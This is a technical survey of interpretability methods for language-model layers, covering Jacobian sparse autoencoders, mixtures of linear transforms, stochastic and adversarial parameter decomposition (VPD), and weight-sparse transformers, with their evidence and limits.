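The Jacobian's sparsity is awkward to measure because its entries for active latents are never exactly zero. Farnik and colleagues count entries above a small threshold, such as 0.01, but this count also falls if all the entries shrink in proportion. They therefore compared several norms of the Jacobian. The norms that depend on all the entries fell, while those that depend mostly on the few largest stayed about the same, so the Jacobian had become slightly smaller, but most of the change was real sparsity.

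### How well the Jacobian measures links

A derivative describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues tested larger ones. They varied one active input latent, held the others fixed, and tracked one active output latent. Of 10,000 such pairs in Pythia-70m, 88% had a linear relationship. Another 10% followed a JumpReLU, staying flat up to a threshold and then jumping to a straight line, and the remaining 2% fitted neither description.

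In Pythia-410m, they subtracted 1 from input latents whose median value was 2.5. The derivative predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In most of the exceptions they examined, the subtraction had pushed the output latent across a jump, so it fell to zero even though its derivative was close to zero. The output SAE's TopK step probably causes many of these jumps, because it zeroes any latent that drops out of the top $k$.

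These results make the Jacobian a fair proxy for the link between two active latents when nothing else changes, but they do not show that the whole layer is linear. For example, if an output latent equals the product $ab$, it is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed, so it passes the test. But the strength of the link from $a$ is $b$, so the link disappears when $b$ is zero. A list of links would include one from $a$ and one from $b$ without showing that the output needs both.

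Some of the data suggest that links are fairly stable across inputs. Among pairs of latents active together in Pythia-70m, the median link strength was about 0.0087 and the median standard deviation across tokens was 0.0022. But half of these pairs were active together on three tokens or fewer in the sample, so this is weak evidence.

Even a strong link may not explain much. One of the strongest in Pythia-410m connects an input latent and an output latent that both seem to fire just before the "'t" in words like "didn't" and "couldn't". The link shows where the output latent gets its value, but not what the layer has added. Farnik and colleagues found such pairs generally interpretable, but they considered interpreting them properly a subtle problem and left it to future work.

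*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) ranks the links between two SAEs by importance, removes the least important ones in stages, and measures how much the model's predictions change at each stage. The ranking averages derivatives over a range of latent values, so it is less local than the JSAE penalty. A pair of SAEs scores well if the model's predictions hardly change when only a few links remain.

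Across the MLP layers of a four-layer toy model, JSAEs scored 8.5% better in total than ordinary TopK SAEs. They were 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers, 14% worse in the last, and several times worse in the first, where all the scores were tiny and the penalty was probably poorly tuned. This modest total gain suggests that a much sparser Jacobian does not necessarily mean that far fewer links matter to the model's predictions.

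Fillingham and colleagues also had to replace the model's layer normalisation, because it makes every input to the MLP depend on all the others, so the efficient formula no longer applies. They could not train JSAEs across a whole transformer block. Their alternative, the Staircase SAE, gives each layer all the latents of earlier layers plus some new ones, so a feature that passes through unchanged can keep its latent. Relative to the number of possible links, Staircase SAEs scored about 60% better than TopK SAEs. But sharing latents greatly increases that number, and across MLP blocks the absolute scores were worse in three of the four layers.

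A reader of Farnik's post *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, which announced the paper, raised a more basic objection. The reader asked why one wouldn't prune the model's weights instead, since the method seems to sparsify the computation of the autoencoders rather than that of the language model. The definition of $f_s$ partly answers this. It includes the model's own MLP layer, so each entry of the Jacobian is a real sensitivity of that layer, measured along the SAEs' directions. Pruning would produce a different and simpler model, whereas training a JSAE is a search for coordinates in which the existing layer is already simple.

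The objection is stronger for whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. A part of the output that no latent represents has no links in the Jacobian, however many inputs it depends on. Training can therefore lower the penalty by leaving densely connected parts out of the output dictionary. This would explain why a large $\lambda$ damages the output SAE, though nobody has shown that it is the cause. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian does not by itself imply a sparse graph of the computation. Their method also handles only one MLP layer at a time. Their implementation covers only GPT-2-style MLPs, while most recent models use gated layers, which multiply two sets of hidden values together.

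### Links that stay the same on every input

The links that a JSAE finds can differ from token to token. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a report on an early-stage project, instead describes a single set of links for all inputs, running through all six layers of Pythia-70m. The method trains a cross-layer transcoder for the MLP outputs and an SAE for the attention output at each layer. As in any transcoder, the weight between an earlier latent and a later one is the dot product of a decoder direction and an encoder direction. If $V$ is the matrix of these weights, the method also learns a matrix $M$ of zeros and ones and computes the later latents as

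$$z_{\text{later}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{earlier}} (M \odot V)\, z_{\text{earlier}}\Big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Two latents are either always connected or never connected. This removes the need for a threshold below which a link is ignored, and training can delete the weights between latents that are never active together, which make ordinary transcoder weights so hard to interpret. It can also keep negative weights, through which one latent suppresses another.

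Each training step runs the dictionaries once on the model's real activations and once through the masked links alone. The loss penalises reconstruction errors in both runs and the number of links, and a further term keeps the masked run close to the ordinary one. If training used only the masked run, the dictionaries could become a new model that reproduces the activations through a different mechanism. Attention patterns still come from the original model, so the method does not explain them.

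The reconstruction error fell as the number of links rose, but it stayed high even with every link in place, because each layer passes its errors on to the next. Many latents also died during training. One surviving latent, for capitalised words after "of", had 169 links to earlier latents, most of which seemed to fire on "of" in different contexts. If a single latent had represented "of", one link would have been enough. The post predicts obvious gains in interpretability only for latents with fewer than about 20 links.

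This example shows how the two kinds of sparsity can conflict. Keeping few latents active favors a narrow latent for each context of "of", while keeping few links requires a broad one. Including both kinds of latent does not solve the problem. The post cites an argument by Lucius Bushnaq that a model may use "elephant" in some computations and "animal" in others. If latents for both were active on the same token, the reconstruction would include the animal part twice.

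### Mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues presented the mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) in July 2025 as a preliminary update on unfinished work. Like a transcoder, a MOLT learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, but its units are matrices:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x.$$

Each transform $t$ has a gate and a matrix. The gate opens when $x$ points far enough along the direction $e_t$, and its value sets how strongly the transform acts. The matrix is the product of two narrow matrices, $U_t$ and $V_t$. $V_t$ reads $r_t$ directions of the input, and $U_t$ writes to $r_t$ directions of the output. A transcoder latent always writes the same vector, scaled up or down, whereas a transform's output also depends on the rest of $x$.

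Barez and colleagues illustrate the advantage with modular addition, which a rotation matrix can perform. Suppose a model represents the last digit $n$ of a number as a point on a circle, at an angle of $36n$ degrees. Adding 3 then means rotating by 108 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos 108^\circ & -\sin 108^\circ \\ \sin 108^\circ & \cos 108^\circ \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \cos 36n^\circ \\ \sin 36n^\circ \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 36(n+3)^\circ \\ \sin 36(n+3)^\circ \end{pmatrix}.$$

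For $n = 9$, the angle goes from 324 to 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72 degrees, the position of 2. The same rank-two matrix works for all ten digits, with a gate that opens whenever the other number ends in 3. Ten such transforms, one for each last digit of the other number, cover every pair of last digits, whereas a lookup table needs a hundred entries. This example shows that a MOLT can express the solution, but training may not find it.

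The sparsity penalty is the gate's value multiplied by the size of the matrix,

$$\lambda \sum_t \|U_t V_t\|_F \;\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t),$$

either as it stands or passed through a function such as tanh. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is there for the same reason as the decoder norm in a CLT's penalty.

Giving every transform a full-rank matrix would take too many parameters. A transform of rank $r$ has about as many parameters as $r$ transcoder latents, since each unit of rank, like each latent, reads one direction and writes one direction. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got their best results by mixing five ranks, from 512 down to 32. Each time they halved the rank, they doubled the number of transforms, from $N$ at rank 512 to $16N$ at rank 32. Each rank therefore gets roughly the same share of the parameters, and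 all $31N$ transforms together have about as many parameters as a transcoder with $2{,}560N$ latents. At equal parameter counts, a mixture of ranks did better than a single rank.

### Why rank matters

The rank of a Jacobian is the number of independent directions in which a layer's output can respond to small changes in its input. An MLP layer's Jacobian is a sum over its active neurons and can have a high rank. Paulo and colleagues had already noted the contrast with transcoders when they proposed the skip connection. For a transcoder with ReLU latents,

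$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}.$$

Each term has rank one, so the rank of the sum is at most the number of active latents. For a MOLT, with $g_t = e_t \cdot x - b_t$, the product rule gives

$$J_{\text{MOLT}}(x) = \sum_{t\ \text{active}} U_t\left(\phi(g_t)\, V_t + \phi'(g_t)\, V_t\, x\, e_t^{\top}\right).$$

The second term in the brackets is there because changing $x$ also changes the gate. $U_t$ has only $r_t$ columns, so each active transform adds at most $r_t$ to the rank. Ten active transforms, two of each size, could reach a rank of 1,984 if the residual stream has at least that many dimensions, compared with a maximum of ten for ten active transcoder latents.

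The limit on rank also limits how closely a transcoder can match the original layer's Jacobian. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. For any matrix of rank $r$, the cosine similarity to the original Jacobian is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}}.$$

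If the original Jacobian had 1,000 equal singular values, a transcoder with 50 active latents could reach a cosine similarity of at most $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22, even if it predicted the layer's output perfectly on the training data. Real singular values are unequal, which raises this maximum. Lindsey and colleagues say the limit on rank is probably why their MOLTs matched the original Jacobian more closely than transcoders did at the same L0.

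But L0 understates the complexity of MOLTs. It counts ten active transforms as ten units whether each has rank 32 or 512, and the ten in the example above contain as many parameters as roughly 2,000 transcoder latents. Lindsey and colleagues matched total parameters in their comparisons, not the number used on a token. A MOLT is simpler in a useful sense only if a person can understand each matrix as one operation, without examining its directions one by one.

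Separate evidence suggests that a few active maps can approximate a trained MLP layer. A mixture of experts is a layer of many small networks, of which only a few run on each token. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) trained such mixtures to imitate MLP layers in pretrained models, including the middle layer of Pythia-410m. The mixtures approximated the layers well with far fewer active parameters than the originals. The paper links this to sparse activations, because if the input contains only a few feature directions, the layer needs to be accurate only along those directions. The result doesn't show that the original layer works by switching between maps.

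### How to interpret a transform

To interpret a transform, researchers have to find out when it acts and what it does. Finding out when it acts is fairly easy, because they can look at the text that opens its gate, as they would for a transcoder latent. Lindsey and colleagues found one high-rank transform that acts on full stops and another on Spanish text. High-rank transforms were active more often than low-rank ones but seemed equally easy to label.

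Interpreting a transform is harder because it has no fixed output direction. A MOLT therefore needs SAEs alongside it to identify the layer's input and output features. Lindsey and colleagues first calculated $e_j^{\top} U_t V_t\, d_s$, which measures how strongly transform $t$ connects input latent $s$ to output latent $j$. The largest values were hard to interpret, probably because many of the pairs play no part in the model's behaviour, as with the fixed weights between transcoder latents.

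They had more success with attribution graphs for single prompts. With the gates held fixed, the formula for a MOLT splits the contribution of latent $s$ to latent $j$ through the MLP layer into one term per transform:

$$A_{s \to j} = a_s \sum_{t} \phi(g_t)\left(e_j^{\top} U_t V_t\, d_s\right),$$

where $a_s$ is the value of latent $s$. The nodes of the graph are SAE latents, and researchers can label each edge with the transforms that carried it. Lindsey and colleagues compare the role of transforms to that of attention heads, which also carry information from one feature to another. The comparison extends to a weakness of these graphs, since an edge calculated with fixed gates doesn't show why the gates opened.

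Some of the labelled edges described recognisable operations, but many did not. Many edges ran through transforms that respond to common words such as "is" or "Assistant", and it was unclear what these transforms contributed. Other labels were redundant. In one graph, a "France" latent fed a "Paris" latent through a "France" transform, where a "capital of" transform would have been more informative. Lindsey and colleagues also found the graphs more unwieldy than those built from transcoders, and did not conclude that MOLTs are strictly better.

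### Shared weights and layers that are sparse from the start

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar method independently. Their Mixture of Decoders keeps a dense set of hidden units $z$, as many as the original MLP has neurons, and applies a few selected matrices to them:

$$\text{MxD}(x) = \sum_{n} a_n W_n^{\top} z, \qquad W_n = D\,\text{diag}(c_n).$$

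On each token, all but $K$ of the coefficients $a_n$ are zero. The matrices $W_n$ all share $D$, and each has its own vector $c_n$, which rescales the columns of $D$. If no entry of $c_n$ is zero, the rescaling is reversible, so $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$.

Sharing $D$ saves many parameters. For GPT-2 small, Oldfield and colleagues use 21,490 matrices of size 3,072 by 768. Storing them separately would take about 51 billion numbers, while $D$ and all the vectors $c_n$ together take about 19 million. The design also extends to gated MLP layers, because it can compute its hidden units the same way they do. Oldfield and colleagues report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

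The saving has a price in interpretability, which is clear when the sum is written another way:

$$\text{MxD}(x) = \Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) \odot \left(D^{\top} z\right).$$

The factor on the right is an ordinary dense MLP that runs on every token, and the sparse part only rescales each coordinate of its output. The full rank therefore comes from a shared dense computation that $K$ does not include, much as a skip transcoder gets extra rank from its skip matrix. A MOLT has no such shared part, and its matrices act directly on the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms have narrower and more interpretable roles, but they regard the comparison as open.

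All of these methods approximate a layer that training has already produced. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, instead trains language models whose MLP layers are sparse from the start. Each new layer has a large pool of linear neurons and a gating network that selects $k$ of them for each token:

$$\text{layer}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{selected}} g_i\, w^{\text{out}}_i \left(w^{\text{in}}_i\right)^{\top} x.$$

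Schug uses $k = 8$, and the full layer adds up several such sums in parallel. The only nonlinear step is the selection, so once the gating weights $g_i$ are known, each sum is a linear map of rank at most eight. In a transcoder, low rank is a fault because the original layer has higher rank. Schug's sparse layer is itself the original, so there is no reconstruction error and no need to check whether a substitute uses the same mechanism.

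Removing the neurons' nonlinearity did not make the models worse. Schug compared versions with 1.2 billion parameters by perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. The linear version scored 18.2, while versions with a standard activation function scored between 20.6 and 21.1. With the same training compute, the sparse models were competitive with models that had ordinary MLP layers or mixtures of experts. All the training runs were small by current standards.

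Schug's interpretability study used a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Two tokens that select similar neurons with similar weights go through similar linear maps, so one can study a token's map by looking up its nearest neighbours in other stories. The neighbours of "dog" included other animals, and those of the name "Max" were mostly other names. "Wore" had no close neighbours and no evident pattern. This method shows which tokens the model processes alike, but not what the shared map does to them.

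Schug's approach requires training models this way from the start, so it can't explain models already in use. Each linear neuron is a rank-one matrix that affects the output only on tokens for which the gating network selects it. Parameter decomposition looks for the same kind of pieces in the weights of ordinary models, which have no gating network to show which pieces are active.

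## Sparse use of weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an existing model, while weight-sparse training produces a new model in which almost every weight is zero on all inputs.

One approach counts the subcomponents a layer uses, and the other counts its nonzero weights. The copying and mixing layers use the same number of subcomponents, but the mixing layer has four nonzero weights and the copying layer has two, so mixing counts twice as much toward a weight-sparse model's total.

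### From attribution to adversarial search

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in early 2025. APD treats all of a model's weights as one long vector and splits it into component vectors that add up to the original. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. It then runs the model with only the $k$ highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. A penalty also pushes each component towards low rank.

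*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why APD was impractical. Each component is as large as the whole model, so a thousand components need a thousand times the memory. Even in toy models, APD found the right components only within a narrow range of settings. It also needs a good value of $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Finally, it relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

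Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. Instead of using gradients and a fixed $k$, SPD trains small networks to predict how much of each subcomponent it can remove on a given input, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts.

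The only input to each of these small networks is a number measuring how strongly the current token activates its subcomponent. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) illustrates why this is not enough for language with the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". Such a network would have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager".

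In May 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use. VPD predicts each subcomponent's importance with one transformer that reads the model's activations across the whole text. It also searches for the subcomponent removals that do the most damage, and penalises subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. Earlier work had applied SPD to only one layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses VPD to decompose all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

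### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets VPD separate computations in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact.

On each token, the importance network gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent to produce its output. A value of 0 means that one can remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To test these values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

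$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

so $m_c$ can lie anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays on in full, one with importance 0 can have any strength from nothing to full, and one with importance 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength. The remainder always has importance 0. Ideally, the model's output would stay the same for every possible choice of the numbers $r_c$.

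In the mixing layer, for example, the subcomponent that reads $b$ has no effect at any strength when $b$ is zero, so its importance can then be 0.

The Goodfire team started with 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of them had more than negligible importance after training, and an average of 205 were important on any one token.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Property it enforces |
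|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under the most damaging masks that a search finds | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance minimality | Causal importance, added up over subcomponents | Minimality: few subcomponents matter on each token |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | Simplicity: each subcomponent does one job |
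| Remainder size | The squared entries of $\Delta$ | Parameter faithfulness: the subcomponents add up to the original weights |

The importance loss sums $|g_c|^p$, and $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the loss at $p = 2$ and about 0.16 at $p = 0.4$. The loss therefore barely penalizes small importances at first, which makes training easier, and by the end it is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

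The frequency loss deals with a weakness of rank as a measure of simplicity. Suppose two unrelated computations write to the same direction $u$ but read from different directions. Their sum still has rank one:

$$u v_A^{\top} + u v_B^{\top} = u\,(v_A + v_B)^{\top}.$$

If the model never uses two subcomponents on the same token, the importance loss is the same whether they are merged or separate. A merged subcomponent that matters on eight tokens adds 8 to the loss, and two separate ones that matter on four tokens each also add 8 in total. The frequency loss multiplies each subcomponent's total $s$ by $\log_2(1+s)$, so the merged version adds $8\log_2 9$, about 25, and the separate version adds $8\log_2 5$, about 19. The team added this loss after finding subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activations pointed along $v_c$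 or against it.

A subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism may span several. VPD can group subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens, although this was rarely necessary because most were interpretable individually. The grouping would miss mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens, as they often do in attention.

The importance network predicts which few subcomponents matter on each token. Its eight layers have about 400 million weights, six times as many as the whole model under study. Masking subcomponents tests whether these predictions are right, but the decomposition does not explain how the network makes them or why a subcomponent matters on one token and not on another.

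### Why every combination of removals has to work

It isn't enough to use a weaker test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once and checks that the output stays the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows this with a deliberately spurious decomposition. For each training input $x$, the decomposition includes an invented low-rank component $\theta_x$ that alone makes the model give the right output on $x$ and is labeled important only on $x$. This decomposition passes the test, but anyone could construct its components without looking inside the model. They amount to a lookup table of the training data and would fail on new inputs.

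A small case shows how the stricter test rules this out. Suppose the copying layer's training data contains only the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The components

$$\theta_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

each give the right output on their own input. They don't add up to the original matrix, but the remainder can supply the difference. On the input $(1,0)$, $\theta_1$ alone gives $(1,0)$, and so does the full sum with the remainder. But if $\theta_2$ stays on while the remainder is off, the output is $(1.5, 0.5)$. The supposedly unimportant $\theta_2$ does interfere, so the decomposition fails.

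The same requirement discourages feature splitting. If VPD replaced one general subcomponent with many narrow ones, each would have to be harmless when switched on for inputs that the others handle. With four times as many subcomponents available, VPD still used about the same number.

The requirement also identifies subcomponents that cancel each other out. If one subcomponent raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Under the weaker test, both could be classed as unimportant, while VPD has to count both as important.

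The main benefit is that explanations of different inputs can be combined. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input, another set explains the output on a second, and all the other subcomponents are harmless in any combination, then the two sets together still give the right output on both inputs. In principle, one could combine explanations of single inputs in this way until they explain the whole model. With the lookup table, every added component would break the explanations already found.

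There are too many combinations to test, so SPD samples them at random, which can miss serious failures. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Under random masks the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 0.3. But a mask that keeps the 50 that push up and removes the 50 that push down changes the output by 5. VPD therefore uses gradient ascent to adjust some of the masks to make the output as wrong as possible, and trains the decomposition to stay accurate under them. When the Goodfire team trained without this adversarial loss, they could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

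*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also explains why a decomposition shouldn't have to be completely robust. A model in superposition may contain many circuits that it isn't using on a given input, each of which adds a little noise. This noise is harmless because it mostly cancels, so we would like to count these circuits as unimportant. But an adversary free to choose which circuits to remove will remove only those whose noise is negative, and the remaining noise will add up to a large total, as it did with the 100 subcomponents. Requiring full robustness would therefore rule out a decomposition that most people would regard as correct.

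As a compromise, the team stops the adversary from tailoring its masks to individual texts. In evaluation, the adversary must use the same values of $r_c$ for every text in a batch, and in training it carries its values over from one batch to the next while the texts change. An attack then succeeds only if it exploits a flaw that recurs across many inputs. This is closer to how people would use a decomposition. Someone who removed a model's knowledge of biology would want the model to behave as before on other subjects, and their choice of subcomponents to remove is unlikely to be tuned to the noise on some unrelated text.

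Researchers have not settled how robust a decomposition should be. The published decomposition withstands a short search for damaging masks but not a long one, and the team expects better training could improve this. The team suggests requiring enough robustness to cover the removals that researchers would realistically make, on the inputs they care about. This is sensible, but it makes mechanistic faithfulness a matter of degree, and a claim of faithfulness means little unless it is reported with the strength of the search used to test it.

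### Staying inside the original architecture

Goodfire's main argument for VPD is that it assumes less than transcoders do about what the model computes. A transcoder has a different form from the original layer and can represent computations that the layer can't, so researchers have to guess the right form in advance. VPD's subcomponents are only a new set of coordinates for the existing weights, and any fixed choice of masks gives weights that the original network could have had. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes this as explaining the computation in the model's own terms.

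This is an advantage, but unlike an ordinary transformer, the sparse version of the model uses different weights on each token. The importance network selects these weights using activations from the whole text, including later tokens. VPD also assumes that rank-one pieces are a good starting point.

The same procedure works on any weight matrix, so VPD can also break down the attention patterns that transcoder graphs take as given. At each token, an attention head computes a query, and at each token it might attend to, it computes a key. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and higher scores mean more attention. If $x_t$ is the input at the current token and $x_s$ the input at an earlier one, the score in head $h$ is

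$$\text{score}_h(t,s) = \sum_{c,\,c'} \left(v^{Q}_c \cdot x_t\right)\left(u^{Q,h}_c \cdot u^{K,h}_{c'}\right)\left(v^{K}_{c'} \cdot x_s\right).$$

Each term pairs one query subcomponent with one key subcomponent. The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate them, and the middle factor measures how well they match in that head. (The model also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the middle factor changes with the distance between the tokens.)

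A layer's query matrix contains the queries of all its heads, so one subcomponent can act in several heads. Earlier work mostly treated each head as a unit, although computations can be spread over several. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, most of the query and key subcomponents in the model's second layer had weight in every head. This alone is weak evidence that they act across heads, since a subcomponent could have weight in a head without doing anything useful there.

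The evidence is better for attention to the most recent tokens. One query subcomponent in this layer is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. In several heads, they match strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones. The team removed different query subcomponents from the model, and only the removal of this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution to the attention scores removed that attention in every head that had much of it. The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that is for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens and is important on 16% of tokens. Together they direct attention back to the last such boundary.

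A more selective example involves verbs such as "is" and "seems". One query subcomponent responds strongly to most of these verbs, but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. A query has no effect without a matching key, and this subcomponent matches two keys, one for "it" and another mainly for "there", so it has no matching key after "she". The subcomponent also sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

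These are among the clearest accounts of attention spread across heads, but they come from one layer of a small model. They explain where the model attends better than they explain why. The work offers only guesses about what later layers do with the information about boundaries, for instance that it helps to close brackets.

### Few weights, but not necessarily few steps

MLP layers show why the team calls a short list of weights only a proxy for a simple computation. A subcomponent of an MLP layer's first matrix writes a pattern across the model's 3,072 neurons, and a subcomponent of its second matrix reads another pattern from them. How the first affects the second depends on the nonlinear function at every neuron involved and on what other subcomponents add to the same neurons. The same difficulty arises with two SAEs on either side of an MLP layer, and none of VPD's losses penalises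 it directly.

The team draws attribution graphs between subcomponents, but each edge uses a gradient to reduce a nonlinear interaction on one prompt to a single number, so the graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output. A preliminary analysis suggests that the interactions are simpler than they might have been. The team speculates that this is a side effect of removability, since it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if they all interact.

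It is also unclear whether VPD will work on much larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) trained it on single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, and found that the interpretability of the resulting subcomponents was about at chance level. The paper attributes this to the training signal, which has to pass back from the model's final output through many layers. VPD needs careful tuning, so another team's poor result may partly reflect its settings. Still, nobody has published a successful VPD decomposition of a model this large.

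Their alternative trains each decomposition at the output of the matrix itself:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|Wx - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a - \hat{a}\|^2.$$

Here $a$ is a residual stream vector and $\hat{a}$ is its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained alongside the weight components. Each SAE latent also switches its weight component on or off, with $g_c$ equal to 1 when latent $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. Every weight component therefore has a matching activation feature. The components were much easier to interpret in the larger models.

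Cao and colleagues dropped the VPD losses that train components to sum to the original weights and to be removable, because these losses gave mixed or worse results in their tests. Without them, nothing in the training rules out a lookup table. The paper also shows that a transcoder is a special case of its formulation. The method therefore scales partly by returning to matching a layer's output with a few active units. Like a transcoder, it may match the output well while using a different mechanism from the original layer.

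### Training models with few nonzero weights

Weight-sparse training makes the model's own parts few enough to study, so researchers don't have to search for hidden ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code under a strict limit on nonzero weights. After each training step, they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The limit started loose and tightened during training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also limited activations at certain points in the model, keeping about a quarter nonzero at each.

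Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates or neurons. With these coordinates and neurons as the features, every nonzero weight is a link, and the links are the same on every input. As in Schug's models, there is no reconstruction error.

The approach also deals with interference weights, such as the weights between transcoder latents that are never active together. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that even a perfect set of features would have these weights, because the features would have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that the great advantage of weight sparsity is that it guarantees sparse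 links with no interference weights. JSAEs encourage sparse links but can't guarantee them.

Making a model's weights sparser can reduce its capability. Gao and colleagues measure capability by how well a model predicts code, and interpretability by the average size of the smallest circuits that can perform 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. When a sparse and a dense model predicted equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. For a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer nonzero ones made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, because the nonzero weights could then go in more places.

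Widening the models has not removed the trade-off. The researchers could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Their sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Better software might reduce this, but the researchers don't expect weight-sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones.

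A circuit can be small without its individual weights being understandable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single nonzero weights from MLP layers are understandable. They set one weight to zero, collected the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. They then tested the best rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most one quarter.

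By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues had a reliable description, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Weight sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that this procedure could find. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Jacob Drori argues in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that a readable circuit may also leave out part of what the sparse model does.

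### Bridges to existing models

Studying a weight-sparse model explains only that model, and the models people use are dense. Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model to match an existing dense model layer by layer. Before each attention layer and each MLP layer, a bridge translates between the two models' activations. Its encoder turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and its decoder turns them back. A bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's residual stream.

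Training also uses hybrid runs, because accurate translation alone would not make the sparse model compute in the same way as the dense one. A hybrid run starts in one model, crosses a bridge at some layer, and finishes in the other. The loss penalises any difference between the hybrid run's predictions and the dense model's. The sparse model therefore has to produce activations that the dense model's later layers can use, and to continue correctly from the activations of the dense model's earlier layers.

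The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a coordinate that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, changed this coordinate to its single-quote value, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit made it treat a line of code beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while", which ends in a colon, but the effect was weaker.

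These preliminary results show that the two models share some representations, but not that they use the same steps. The hybrid runs check the sparse model at every layer, but within a layer the sparse model can still compute the right activations in a different way, as a transcoder can.

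## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known

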